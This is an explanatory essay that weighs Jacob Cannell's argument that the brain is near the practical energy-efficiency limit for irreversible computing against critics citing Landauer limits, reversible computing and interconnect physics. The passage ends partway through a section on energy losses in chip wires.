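# Does the brain's energy efficiency limit how far near-term computer hardware can surpass it?

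## The brain's power budget and the argument built on it

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Large computers draw far more, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far engineers can improve on the brain's energy efficiency. Some argue that the brain is already close to the efficiency limit of ordinary computing hardware. They conclude that building a machine as capable as a person will use up most of the improvement such hardware has left, so AI will then move beyond human level slowly. Others reply that physics allows computers vastly more efficient than the brain, or that efficiency hardly matters because a data centre can draw as many megawatts as its owner will pay for.

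### Twenty watts

Power is the rate of energy use, and one watt is one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts therefore uses about 1.7 million joules a day, a little under half a kilowatt-hour. *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a 2025 review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, reports that the brain makes up about 2% of body weight and accounts for about 20% of the body's resting metabolism.

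Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain's power use. Lower figures are also common. Jamadar and colleagues give about 17 watts, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives 12, and Jacob Cannell, whose online essay *Brain Efficiency* makes the argument at issue, gives 10. Authors do not all measure the same thing. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, treat the "oft-quoted" 20 watts as the glucose available to the brain, and base their own calculations on ATP, the molecule that cells make from glucose and use for energy. A factor of two matters little here, since some of the quantities in dispute differ by factors of millions.

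Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest, or about one watt for a brain using 20 watts. The evidence is indirect because measuring ATP in a living human brain is highly invasive, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* Researchers instead track glucose with positron-emission tomography and blood flow with magnetic resonance imaging. Earlier estimates of the increase ranged from 0.5–1% to 12%, according to *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* (2015).

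Thinking through a demanding task takes more than the extra watt, because it also relies on all the machinery that runs while the brain rests. A resting brain regulates the body, consolidates memories and wanders between thoughts of the past and future. Its cells also maintain the voltages that keep them ready to signal, which takes at least half of the brain's energy, according to Quanta Magazine. A comparison with a computer should therefore count the brain's full 20 watts, just as a server's electricity use includes what it draws while idle.

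### Spikes, operations and wires

The brain contains about 10¹¹ neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it can trigger the release of molecules that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Neurons fire about four times a second on average, according to Quanta Magazine, and a spike that reaches a synapse triggers this release only about 20% of the time.

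Engineers measure computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. To put brains on the same scale, authors often count a synaptic operation (what one synapse does when a spike reaches it) as one or a few low-precision multiplications and additions. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls such a conversion nontrivial at best and a mismeasurement at worst. Estimates of the brain's total FLOPs also differ widely.

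Efficiency per watt means useful computation per unit of energy. A watt is one joule per second, so operations per second per watt is the same as operations per joule. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared, performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on 21 million watts, or about 80 billion FLOP per joule. Power alone is a poor guide to efficiency because it doesn't measure the work done. Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain's 17 watts with a computing cluster's 2 megawatts and describe a difference of up to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The ratio is about 120,000, which is closer to five.

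Brains and chips both use much of their energy to move signals. The wiring that carries these signals, called the interconnect, consists of metal lines in a chip, and of axons and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs) in a brain. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much; *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) takes these figures from a review by Dally and colleagues. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) estimates that wires and their repeaters dissipate 30–60% of a conventional chip's energy.

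The brain also uses more energy for communication than for computation. Levy and Calvert estimated in 2020 that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes 0.2 watts and long-distance communication over 20 times as much. The 2021 journal version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, raised the ratio to 35. If physics sets a minimum energy for sending a bit along a wire, that minimum constrains both brains and chips.

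### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM described a minimum price, in heat, for erasing information. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, derives it from the reversibility of physical law. Two different states of a closed system can never evolve into the same later state, so information about the past never disappears. When a computer resets a bit that might have been 0 or 1, the record of which it was passes into the surroundings and shows up there as heat. The least heat per erased bit is

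*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ such erasures a second.

Working devices need more than the Landauer minimum for each bit. As Cannell notes, that minimum applies only to a switch that takes infinitely long or errs half the time. A usable signal has to be well above thermal noise, and *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives tens of *kT* per bit as an ambitious yet physically realistic value for future logic. At 40 *kT*, each bit takes about 58 times the Landauer minimum. A thermodynamic limit, which physical law sets for any device, therefore differs from a practical limit, which holds for devices of a stated kind that engineers can expect to build.

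Today's chips compute irreversibly. They hold a bit as electric charge, and when they erase it, all of the stored energy turns into heat, however much it exceeds *kT* ln 2. In a reversible computer, the output of each operation would always determine its input, and the computer could reuse most of the signal energy in the next operation. Its memory would gradually fill with intermediate results, but Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett pointed out that it could free that memory without erasing anything by running the computation backwards once it had the answer.

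Frank knows of no valid argument from fundamental physics that rules out getting ever closer to this ideal, though he says the engineering is really hard. He also expects no other irreversible technology to beat the last generation of CMOS, the technology used in present-day chips, by more than a modest factor. In this debate, "conventional hardware" means irreversible CMOS chips.

### The argument in steps

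The conclusion about AI concerns takeoff, the period when AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. Here is the argument of *Brain Efficiency* in outline.

1. The brain does a great deal of computation per joule.
2. It operates close to the practical limit for its kind of device, one that computes irreversibly and sends signals along wires that dissipate energy. Cannell puts it within about one order of magnitude, from estimates of the least energy its wires and synapses could use.
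3. Conventional chips are devices of the same kind and face the same limit.
4. So hardware will not greatly surpass the brain per watt soon.
5. So AI at human level comes late in the improvement of chips, and little room remains for the further gains that would feed a fast takeoff.

Cannell contrasts this with a world in which the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limit allows. Chips could then improve by that factor after matching the brain. He estimates that this would take perhaps two decades of Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors per chip, which assumes that efficiency doubles every year. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, could make those gains come much sooner. If the brain is already near the limit, chips have no such room to improve.

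Physics and neuroscience can in principle settle steps 1 to 3. Step 4 also needs a forecast, because the limit would not apply to reversible or superconducting machines, so Cannell confines his claim to "non-exotic" hardware. Step 5 relies on the premises that a machine reaches human level only on hardware about as efficient as the brain, and that takeoff depends on better hardware more than on better software or more chips. His essay does not cover the efficiency of learned software. In the discussion beneath *Brain Efficiency*, he agrees that the constraint on AI when he wrote was a lack of knowledge about algorithms, since about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network.

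### Three gaps

Claims that the brain is "efficient" or "near the limit" can refer to any of three distances.

Estimates of how close the brain comes to the thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency differ widely. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times more energy per bit than the theoretical minimum. Measurements in blowflies, cited in *Brain activity and cognition* (2015), gave about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times the Landauer minimum. But in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) calculate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication against a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts, which makes it 79% as efficient as possible.

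These results differ so much because they rest on different ways of counting bits. Ma and Guo treat every new stretch of voltage waveform in their model as an erasure of the old one, and 2.37 watts corresponds to about 8 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. Levy and Calvert estimate a little over 7 bits per second per neuron, which would give less than 10¹² bits a second even across all 10¹¹ neurons. Any estimate of this gap therefore depends largely on how many bits the brain is estimated to erase. The 79% deserves little weight because Ma and Guo themselves call their limit a rough reference.

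Step 4 depends instead on the gap in energy efficiency between the brain and the best conventional chip that engineers could build. That gap could be small even if the brain is a hundred million times above *kT* ln 2, provided that conventional chips can't get near *kT* ln 2 either. Showing that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit is therefore not enough to refute Cannell.

The efficiency gap between the brain and today's chips is the easiest to observe, though its size depends on the measure. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU has about the same raw throughput as the brain but uses 300 watts to the brain's 10, a factor of 30. For running a brain-sized network, he estimates about a kilowatt per copy, a factor of 100. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* makes a separate argument from the energy use of present-day semiconductors. It argues that a superintelligence's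 computations would need far more energy than civilization can supply, so its emergence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Cannell, by contrast, expects machines to match the brain and doubts only that they will quickly far surpass it.

Cannell estimates that GPUs can become 10 to 100 times more efficient before they reach their practical limits. If that is right and the brain is now 30 times more efficient than a GPU, the best conventional chip will be between a third and about three times as efficient as the brain. If the brain uses 20 watts instead of the 10 he assumes, the range becomes two-thirds to about seven times. Both ranges are far below a factor of a million, but they depend on uncertain estimates of how much the brain computes and how much chips can still improve.

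Cannell argues that the brain is near the practical limit for irreversible devices, so conventional chips will not greatly surpass it per watt and takeoff will be slower. Critics who dispute the physics argue that the brain's performance is not a limit and that far more efficient computers can be built. Others, including several commenters on *Brain Efficiency*, argue that energy efficiency does not limit what AI can do, because machines can use far more power than a brain and still be worth running.

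## The case that the brain is close to the practical limit

Cannell estimates the minimum energy that the brain's wiring and synapses could use, then compares it with his figure of 10 watts for the brain's power use. His estimates for wiring and synapses both start from the energy an irreversible computer must spend on each bit to make it reliable.

### The energy of a reliable bit

To store a bit, a device needs two states and an energy barrier that keeps it from slipping out of one and into the other. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, a paper Cannell relies on, model such a device as an electron that sits in one of two wells. Thermal motion sometimes knocks the electron over the barrier and flips the bit. For a barrier of height *E*, the probability of such an error is

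*P* = e^(−*E*/*kT*)

When *E* equals the Landauer minimum, *P* is one half. In SpaceRef's *A map for the future*, the engineer James Meindl expects no future device to operate close to that minimum.

nanoHUB's *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic* turns the formula around to give the energy needed for a chosen error rate, *E* = *kT* ln(1/*P*). Making a bit ten times more reliable therefore takes an extra 2.3 *kT*, which is about 0.06 electronvolts at room temperature. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

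Cannell uses 0.1 eV for a bit of low reliability and 1 eV for a bit of high reliability. His error rates do not all follow from the formula:

| Bit energy | In units of *kT* at 300 K | Error rate Cannell gives | Error rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 eV | 3.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 eV | 39 | 10⁻²⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The figures for the two lower energies roughly agree, but at 1 eV Cannell's error rate is too low by about eight orders of magnitude. He uses that rate to argue that a GPU with 10¹⁰ single-electron transistors, each switching 10⁹ times a second, would make about two errors a month. The formula gives about 160 errors a second. Reducing that to two a month would take about 1.5 eV per bit. The correction raises the minimum energy by half, which slightly strengthens Cannell's case.

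In the discussion beneath *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a critical reply to his work, Cannell cites a later paper by Cavin and colleagues for a workable minimum of around 1 eV, which is about 56 times the Landauer minimum. Another comment there gives the paper's values as 0.5 eV for interconnect and 1.7 eV for memory. Cannell counts the whole electronvolt as energy used because, he says, brains lose all of it as heat, as present-day chips do.

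### Wires as rows of tiles

Cannell divides a wire into tiles, each the shortest stretch that could hold a bit. He sets the tile length to the electron's wavelength, about 1.2 nanometres at 1 eV, which he rounds to 1 nanometre. In his model, a signal moves along the wire from tile to tile, and thermal noise can corrupt it at every tile. Each tile therefore requires a full bit energy, which an ordinary wire loses as heat.

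At 1 eV per tile, the cost is about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. A millimetre contains a million nanometres, so sending one bit one millimetre takes

10⁻¹⁹ J × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹³ J, or 100 femtojoules.

At 0.1 eV, Cannell gets 10 femtojoules. An electron with that energy has a wavelength of nearly 4 nanometres, and tiles of that length would lower the figure to about 4 femtojoules.

Real chip wires use similar amounts of energy. A 2013 paper by Park and colleagues, which Cannell cites, reports 40.4 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell takes the agreement as support for the model. Critics reply that it is a coincidence of engineering, because a voltage does not travel down a metal wire by hopping from electron to electron.

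To apply the model to the brain, Cannell needs its total length of wiring and the rate at which the wiring carries information. His figures imply about 10⁹ metres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. He assumes an average of 10 bits per second, close to the 7 or so per neuron that Levy and Calvert estimate. The minimum power for the brain's wiring is then

10¹⁸ nm × 10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 watt.

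Less reliable signalling would bring it down to about 0.1 watts.

Estimates of the energy real axons use fall in or near the same range. Cannell cites Ralph Merkle's estimate that a spike uses about 5 femtojoules for each millimetre it travels between gaps in the axon's insulating sheath. Per nanometre, that is less than twice the Landauer minimum. At that energy, by the error formula, about 30% of bits would flip at every one-nanometre tile.

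In a physics master's thesis, *Comparing The Intrinsic Hardware Efficiency Of The Human Brain*, Widjaja (2023) gets a higher figure. The thesis treats a neuron's membrane as a capacitor that a spike charges to about 70 millivolts. For a cell body and one millimetre of uninsulated axon, this takes about 100 femtojoules. Currents and voltages recorded in cats and rats give 43 and 30 femtojoules per spike. If a spike carries about one bit, these results agree with Cannell's to within a factor of a few. The results also depend on assumed dimensions, such as an axon one micrometre wide. Widjaja concludes that silicon uses less energy per bit than the brain, but the thesis compares a spike that travels up to a millimetre with the flip of a single transistor.

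Cannell considers light and superconducting wires as ways to send signals with less loss. Light is far more efficient over long distances, but its wavelength is about a thousand times that of an electron, which makes optical parts too bulky for the short connections that fill most of a chip. In his example, an optical link that needs 5 picojoules (5,000 femtojoules) per bit would use less energy than a wire at 100 femtojoules per millimetre only over distances above 5 centimetres. Superconducting wires could avoid the loss, but he judges them even less practical for the foreseeable future.

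### Synapses as analog multipliers

The same spike affects a receiving neuron more through a strong synapse than through a weak one, so Cannell treats a synapse as multiplying an incoming signal by a stored weight. The multiplication is analog, meaning that the size of a current represents the number. In a synapse, this current consists of ions, each of which crosses or fails to cross at random. More ions average out more of this noise and give a more precise result.

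Cannell calculates the precision in bits as the logarithm of the number of charge carriers, less the information lost to noise. At the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts, he puts the error probability for a single carrier at no less than 0.06. With that value, the relation between the precision *b* and the number of carriers *N* becomes very nearly

*b* = ½ log₂ *N*, or *N* = 2^(2*b*).

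Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits take 2¹⁶ (65,536) carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At about 0.1 eV per carrier, one multiplication uses roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

He estimates that the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses each operate about once every two seconds, and that each operation is equivalent to one to ten simple multiplications. On these estimates, the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, which requires at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

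This estimate depends heavily on the assumed precision. At 5 bits instead of 8, a synapse would need 1,024 carriers and use 64 times less energy. Cannell gives three reasons for choosing 8. Artificial neural networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn. Direct measurements in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, give an average of about 5 bits. Finally, 8 bits is roughly where digital multipliers start to use less energy than analog ones.

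He acknowledges that most synapses have well below 8 bits of precision, but the precise ones use so much more energy that they account for most of the total. If one synapse in ten had 8-bit precision and the rest used almost no energy, the total would be only ten times lower than if all of them had 8-bit precision.

Cannell also points out that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving neuron's membrane in a typical synaptic event. This is evidence that real synapses use about as many carriers as an 8-bit multiplication would need. It is weaker evidence that a machine would need as many to do the same cognitive work, because the count doesn't show how much of that precision the brain relies on.

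Cannell's estimated minimum for wires and synapses together is 0.2 to 2 watts. A 10-watt brain uses 5 to 50 times that, and a 20-watt brain uses 10 to 100 times. His phrase "within an order of magnitude or so" therefore fits his higher estimates of the minimum better than his lower ones.

Levy and Calvert's estimates of actual energy use offer a partial check on Cannell's minimums. Their 2020 estimate for long-distance communication in the cortex is more than 4 watts, about four times Cannell's minimum for the wiring of the whole brain. Their estimate of 0.2 watts for computation suggests that his upper figure of 1 watt for synapses is too high, since a minimum cannot exceed the brain's actual use. However, the two analyses may separate computation from communication differently.

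Cannell also uses GPUs to estimate how close the brain is to the limit. Ten billion ideal single-electron transistors switching a billion times a second would use about 1 watt, while he estimates that the transistors in a real GPU use about 100 watts. Each ideal transistor would also need perhaps ten tiles of wire, so he thinks the true gap is closer to a factor of 10 than of 100. Since he estimates that the brain matches a GPU's throughput on a thirtieth of the power, he infers that the brain is within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit. This inference depends on his estimate of how much the brain computes.

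### Why the brain is as large as it is

The wiring calculation takes the brain's size as given. A brain with the same connections and a tenth of the radius would have a tenth of the wire length, and by the tile model it would need a tenth of the energy for signalling. Cannell therefore concludes that the brain's energy efficiency is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size, and within "a few" orders of magnitude of the limit regardless of size. The first figure applies to future machines only if they can't be much smaller than a brain.

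Cannell estimates from the minimum volume of wires and synapses that the brain's radius could be at most 100 times smaller, and more likely only 10 times smaller. But a smaller brain would be harder to cool. Shrinking the radius tenfold would cut the surface area by a factor of 100, while cutting the energy used by the wires by only a factor of 10 and leaving the energy used by the synapses unchanged. Each square centimetre of surface would therefore have to shed at least ten times as much heat.

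Cannell calculates that if the brain could lose its 10 watts only by radiation, it would get hot enough to boil blood, and that a brain ten times smaller at the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin (900 °C). These figures exaggerate the difficulty of cooling because they assume a surface area of 0.01 square metres, while a sphere with the brain's volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres has nearly five times as much. Blood also carries heat away much faster than radiation would.

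Heat is still a plausible reason for the size of a living brain, because tissue survives only in a narrow range of temperatures. Machines can tolerate much more heat. Zhirnov and colleagues put the practical limit for removing heat from a chip at several hundred watts per square centimetre. Cannell's figure for the brain is 0.1, which would rise to 10 if the brain shrank tenfold in each dimension and used the same power. If coolant could reach its interior, an artificial brain could therefore be much smaller than a natural one and save most of the energy used by wiring. Its synapses would still need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. A 10-watt brain uses 10 to 100 times that minimum, so for compact machines Cannell's case depends mainly on his estimate for synapses.

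For chips, however, Zhirnov and colleagues support his view that heat will stop progress. They calculated that switches running at the minimum energy and packed as densely as physics allows would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, about a thousand times as much as the surface of the Sun. Designers would therefore have to trade speed against density. Zhirnov and colleagues suggest that even new kinds of electronic switch may not improve much on the best CMOS. Running the switches cold would not help, since refrigeration would use more energy than it saved.

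Work on axons gives independent evidence that the brain's components are about as small as they can be. An axon carries a spike by opening channels in its membrane that let ions through, but these channels also open at random. In existing axons, one random opening usually has no effect because the channel closes before many ions get in. In a much thinner axon, a single random opening would often set off a false spike (Castelvecchi, *Faster, Smaller, Better*). Thinner axons would save space and energy, so noise appears to have kept evolution from making them thinner. Laughlin (2014), in *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?*, likewise describes many of the constraints on the brain's energy efficiency as inescapable. The limit on axons comes from their ion channels, though, so it does not apply to metal wires.

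### Why the brain is slow

The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Computers are about a million times faster on both measures. The brain's low voltage explains only part of this gap, since Cannell calculates that transistors running at the same voltages could still switch millions of times a second.

He thinks the main reason is energy. In an irreversible machine, each operation uses a certain amount of energy, so power rises in proportion to speed. If a machine built like the brain used 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second, it would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

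A designer with a fixed power budget can therefore have a small memory that the machine reads very often or a huge memory that it reads slowly. Cannell argues that a system that learns is better off with the huge, slow memory, because it has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses can hold about as many, which he thinks is probably no coincidence. The match is suggestive at best, because it depends on rough assumptions such as compressing what the eye sees to a tenth of a bit per pixel.

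The brain also avoids using most of the energy needed to move data out of memory. A synapse stores its weight and multiplies by it in the same place, while a GPU fetches weights from separate memory chips about 3 centimetres away. By the tile model, moving the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network over that distance takes about 3 kilojoules, and doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over such distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

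GPUs fetch each weight from memory less often by using it for many calculations each time. This is why Cannell's thousand GPUs would run a thousand copies of one brain-sized network at once, at about brain speed, instead of one copy a thousand times faster.

### Circuits and learning

Efficient components could still be part of a wasteful design, so Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits compute in few steps and that the brain learns well from limited data.

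Cannell's main evidence on circuits comes from vision. People recognise complex images in a tenth of a second to one second. Each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only about ten to a hundred sequential steps. He concludes that the brain uses close to the minimum number of steps for such tasks. He adds that artificial networks trained on natural images develop features in their early layers like those found in the visual cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineers have arrived at similar solutions. Some commenters on *Brain Efficiency* reply that evolution and engineers could both have missed a much better algorithm, particularly one with many fast sequential steps, which neurons are too slow to run.

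Cannell does not extend the claim to every task. He thinks there is quite a strong case that the brain's circuits are inefficient for recent skills such as multiplying large numbers.

He compares how people learn with how the AI systems of 2021 learned. The best image classifiers matched a trained human after seeing about 100 labelled examples per category, which he estimates a person could study in a 40-hour week. Language models did worse, and he estimates they would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance, though people also learn what words mean by seeing and handling things.

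Cannell's comparison for the board game Go contains an arithmetic error. He writes that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, reached the level of a human champion after 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. He bases this on 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, but he gives the total as 4 million positions when it is 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, so AlphaZero needed about 100 times as many as the professional. The correction supports his conclusion that there is no sign that the brain learns poorly.

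Cannell's energy calculation is meant to set a limit, but his arguments about circuits and software do not. He writes that it is difficult to make strong statements about circuit efficiency, and in a comment on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* he calls his software argument "softer and less quantitative". He gives the software argument weight mainly because his view of the brain as a general learning system led him to expect, well in advance, that larger neural networks would succeed.

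### What Cannell does and does not claim

Cannell concludes that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine" can be with 10 watts of power, a size limited by cooling, and a lifetime of experience to learn from.

Cannell leaves out reversible and quantum computers, which he accepts could be much more efficient, because he expects brain-sized versions to arrive only after AI has reached human level on conventional chips. He has not always made this restriction clear. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) disputes a claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who predicts that AI will probably wipe out humanity. When challenged on the physics, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and had perhaps sometimes forgotten the qualifier.

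He accepts that AI could surpass people. *Brain Efficiency* lists several advantages that artificial minds would have even on brain-like hardware. They could copy themselves, share parts of what they have learned and grow larger than a human brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he calls AI dangerous and says it could gradually out-compete humans economically, perhaps to the point of extinction.

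He even expects the largest effect of digital minds to come from their speed. He claims that a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. That artificial brain could run much faster than a biological one if its owner were willing to pay for the power.

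## The case that physics allows far more efficient computers

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, claims that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows at its temperature. Cannell disputes this, and their disagreement set off a long technical argument in 2023. Cannell's critics defended Yudkowsky's reading of the physics, and several also attacked the minimum energy per nanometre of wire on which Cannell bases his own estimate.

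### Yudkowsky's half a million

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* includes an imagined conversation, set in 1988, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He expects human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers should reach that speed. Yudkowsky objects that people who understood intelligence well enough could build an equally capable mind that uses less computation than the brain. He argues that a fast chip can perform one after another the steps that slow neurons perform in parallel, but slow neurons cannot in general reproduce a long sequence of fast steps.

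Yudkowsky's other reason is that neurons waste energy. When a neuron fires, ions flood through its membrane, and it must pump thousands of them back across each stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which he says may be close to 100% efficient. That enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger and, by his figure, far less efficient. The brain's "software" for general intelligence is younger still, so he expects it to reach less than 1% of the best possible efficiency.

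Yudkowsky gives no calculation for his figure of half a million times the Landauer minimum. At body temperature it would mean about 1.5 femtojoules per bit, so 20 watts would power roughly 10¹⁶ bit operations a second. The estimates already described for blowfly vision (17 million times the minimum) and human neurons (10⁸ times) put the brain even further from the limit. Half a million is not an extreme figure, though all such estimates depend on the method of counting bits.

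In the 2023 discussion beneath *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky restated the argument by counting molecules. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and thousands of ions then cross the receiving cell's membrane. Each of these movements is irreversible, and Yudkowsky could not see how the process could come within a factor of a thousand of the thermodynamic limit.

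Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also reads a stored weight, multiplies the signal by it and updates the weight, and that it needs many molecules to do this precisely. He accepted that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it did only the work of a single logic gate. Yudkowsky replied that this still didn't explain why the work should take 10,000 molecules.

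Cannell's own relation between precision and charge carriers partly explains why a synapse would use 10,000 molecules. An analog multiplication with that many carriers would have between 6 and 7 bits of precision, so the number is reasonable for a synapse that multiplies this way. But that doesn't mean every computer has to multiply this way.

### What three physicists told Open Philanthropy

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was estimating how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. He asked three physicists whether the Landauer limit could cap the estimate. All three considered about 10²² bit erasures a second a reasonable upper bound for a 20-watt brain, and two expected the brain's actual computation to be well below that.

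David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) records that he expected this process to be very far from the theoretical limit, though he said he did not know. But he and his co-authors found that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude away from it.

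Jess Riedel of NTT Research thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). He gave the example of the nerves that tell a leg to kick, which use far more energy than the limit requires for sending a command with so little information. Researchers have built special-purpose devices that come close to the limit, but no useful large computer does. Riedel called building one an extraordinarily hard engineering problem and guessed that evolution had not solved it either.

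In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank, whose work on reversible computing Cannell cites, said that most biological signalling loses a great deal of energy. A signal in a reversible machine could coast on its own inertia, but the brain relies on diffusion, in which molecules spread by random motion and have no inertia to exploit. Frank could not rule out some nearly reversible chemical processes in the brain, but he assumed they would make only a small difference to the work of simulating it.

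These opinions support Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit. They are less relevant to Cannell's narrower claim, because the conversations did not include a comparison between the brain and the best irreversible machine engineers could build. Wolpert even presumed that evolution had heavily optimised the brain's energy use, given how much of the body's energy it consumes.

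### Losses that physics does not require

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil argues that Cannell treats avoidable energy losses as physical minimums.

Cannell allows 1 eV for a reliable bit. DaemonicSigil accepts that a device needs this energy to hold the bit but denies that it must lose all of it when it erases the bit. Cannell's equation appears in a paper by Frank, in a section where Frank temporarily assumes that the device loses all the energy. In the next section, Frank explains that a device can recover part of it. Only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat, no matter how reliable the bit is.

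This is consistent with Wolpert's account, in which the energy a computation requires is the Landauer cost plus whatever the physical process wastes, and even an erasure can in principle waste nothing. But computing quickly may make zero waste unreachable. Frank told Open Philanthropy that the biggest challenge in reversible computing is improving the trade-off between speed and energy loss. He knew of no fundamental limit to that improvement but thought there might be one.

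The two sides ended up agreeing about present-day hardware. DaemonicSigil accepted that a machine needs about 1 eV per bit if it discards all of each bit's energy.

The largest numerical gap concerns multiplication. Cannell's analog multiplier uses roughly 6,000 eV to multiply at 8-bit precision. DaemonicSigil replies that a digital computer could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then discard both of them. Discarding 16 bits at about 0.02 eV each comes to

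2 × 8 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV,

nearly 19,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain benefits from the random noise in analog signals, a digital machine could take in randomness from its surroundings. By the same physics that makes erasure costly, absorbing a random bit yields a little energy.

The 0.32 eV figure is a sound thermodynamic bound but a poor guide to the energy conventional chips need, because a multiplier produces many intermediate bits and an ordinary circuit erases those too. Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil had not analysed any workable multiplier or the wiring it would need. He estimated that at 8 bits, ordinary digital multipliers are only about as energy-efficient as analog ones. A machine could approach 0.32 eV only by not erasing its intermediate results, which would make it a reversible computer.

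DaemonicSigil's remaining objection is that moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell dismisses light and superconducting wires as impractical. DaemonicSigil answers that this is a judgement about engineering, which will no longer hold if someone makes either technology practical or finds another that is.

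### Why wires in chips lose energy

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes explains the losses in ordinary metal wires. Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, credits the central idea to Eli Yablonovitch, a professor at Berkeley.

A chip sends a bit by setting a wire to one of two voltages, which a transistor at the far end detects. The wire and the conductors around it form a capacitor, a structure that stores charge. Changing the wire's voltage means charging or discharging that capacitor, and the energy lost each time is about

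*E* = *CV*²

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. A longer wire has more capacitance, so the loss grows with distance. Halving the voltage cuts it by a factor of four.

Transistors need a high voltage to limit leakage. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, so its leakage follows the same rule as bit errors, falling tenfold for every 60 millivolts. Byrnes therefore allows a voltage of 20 times *kT*/*q*, or about 500 millivolts, where *q* is the charge of an electron.

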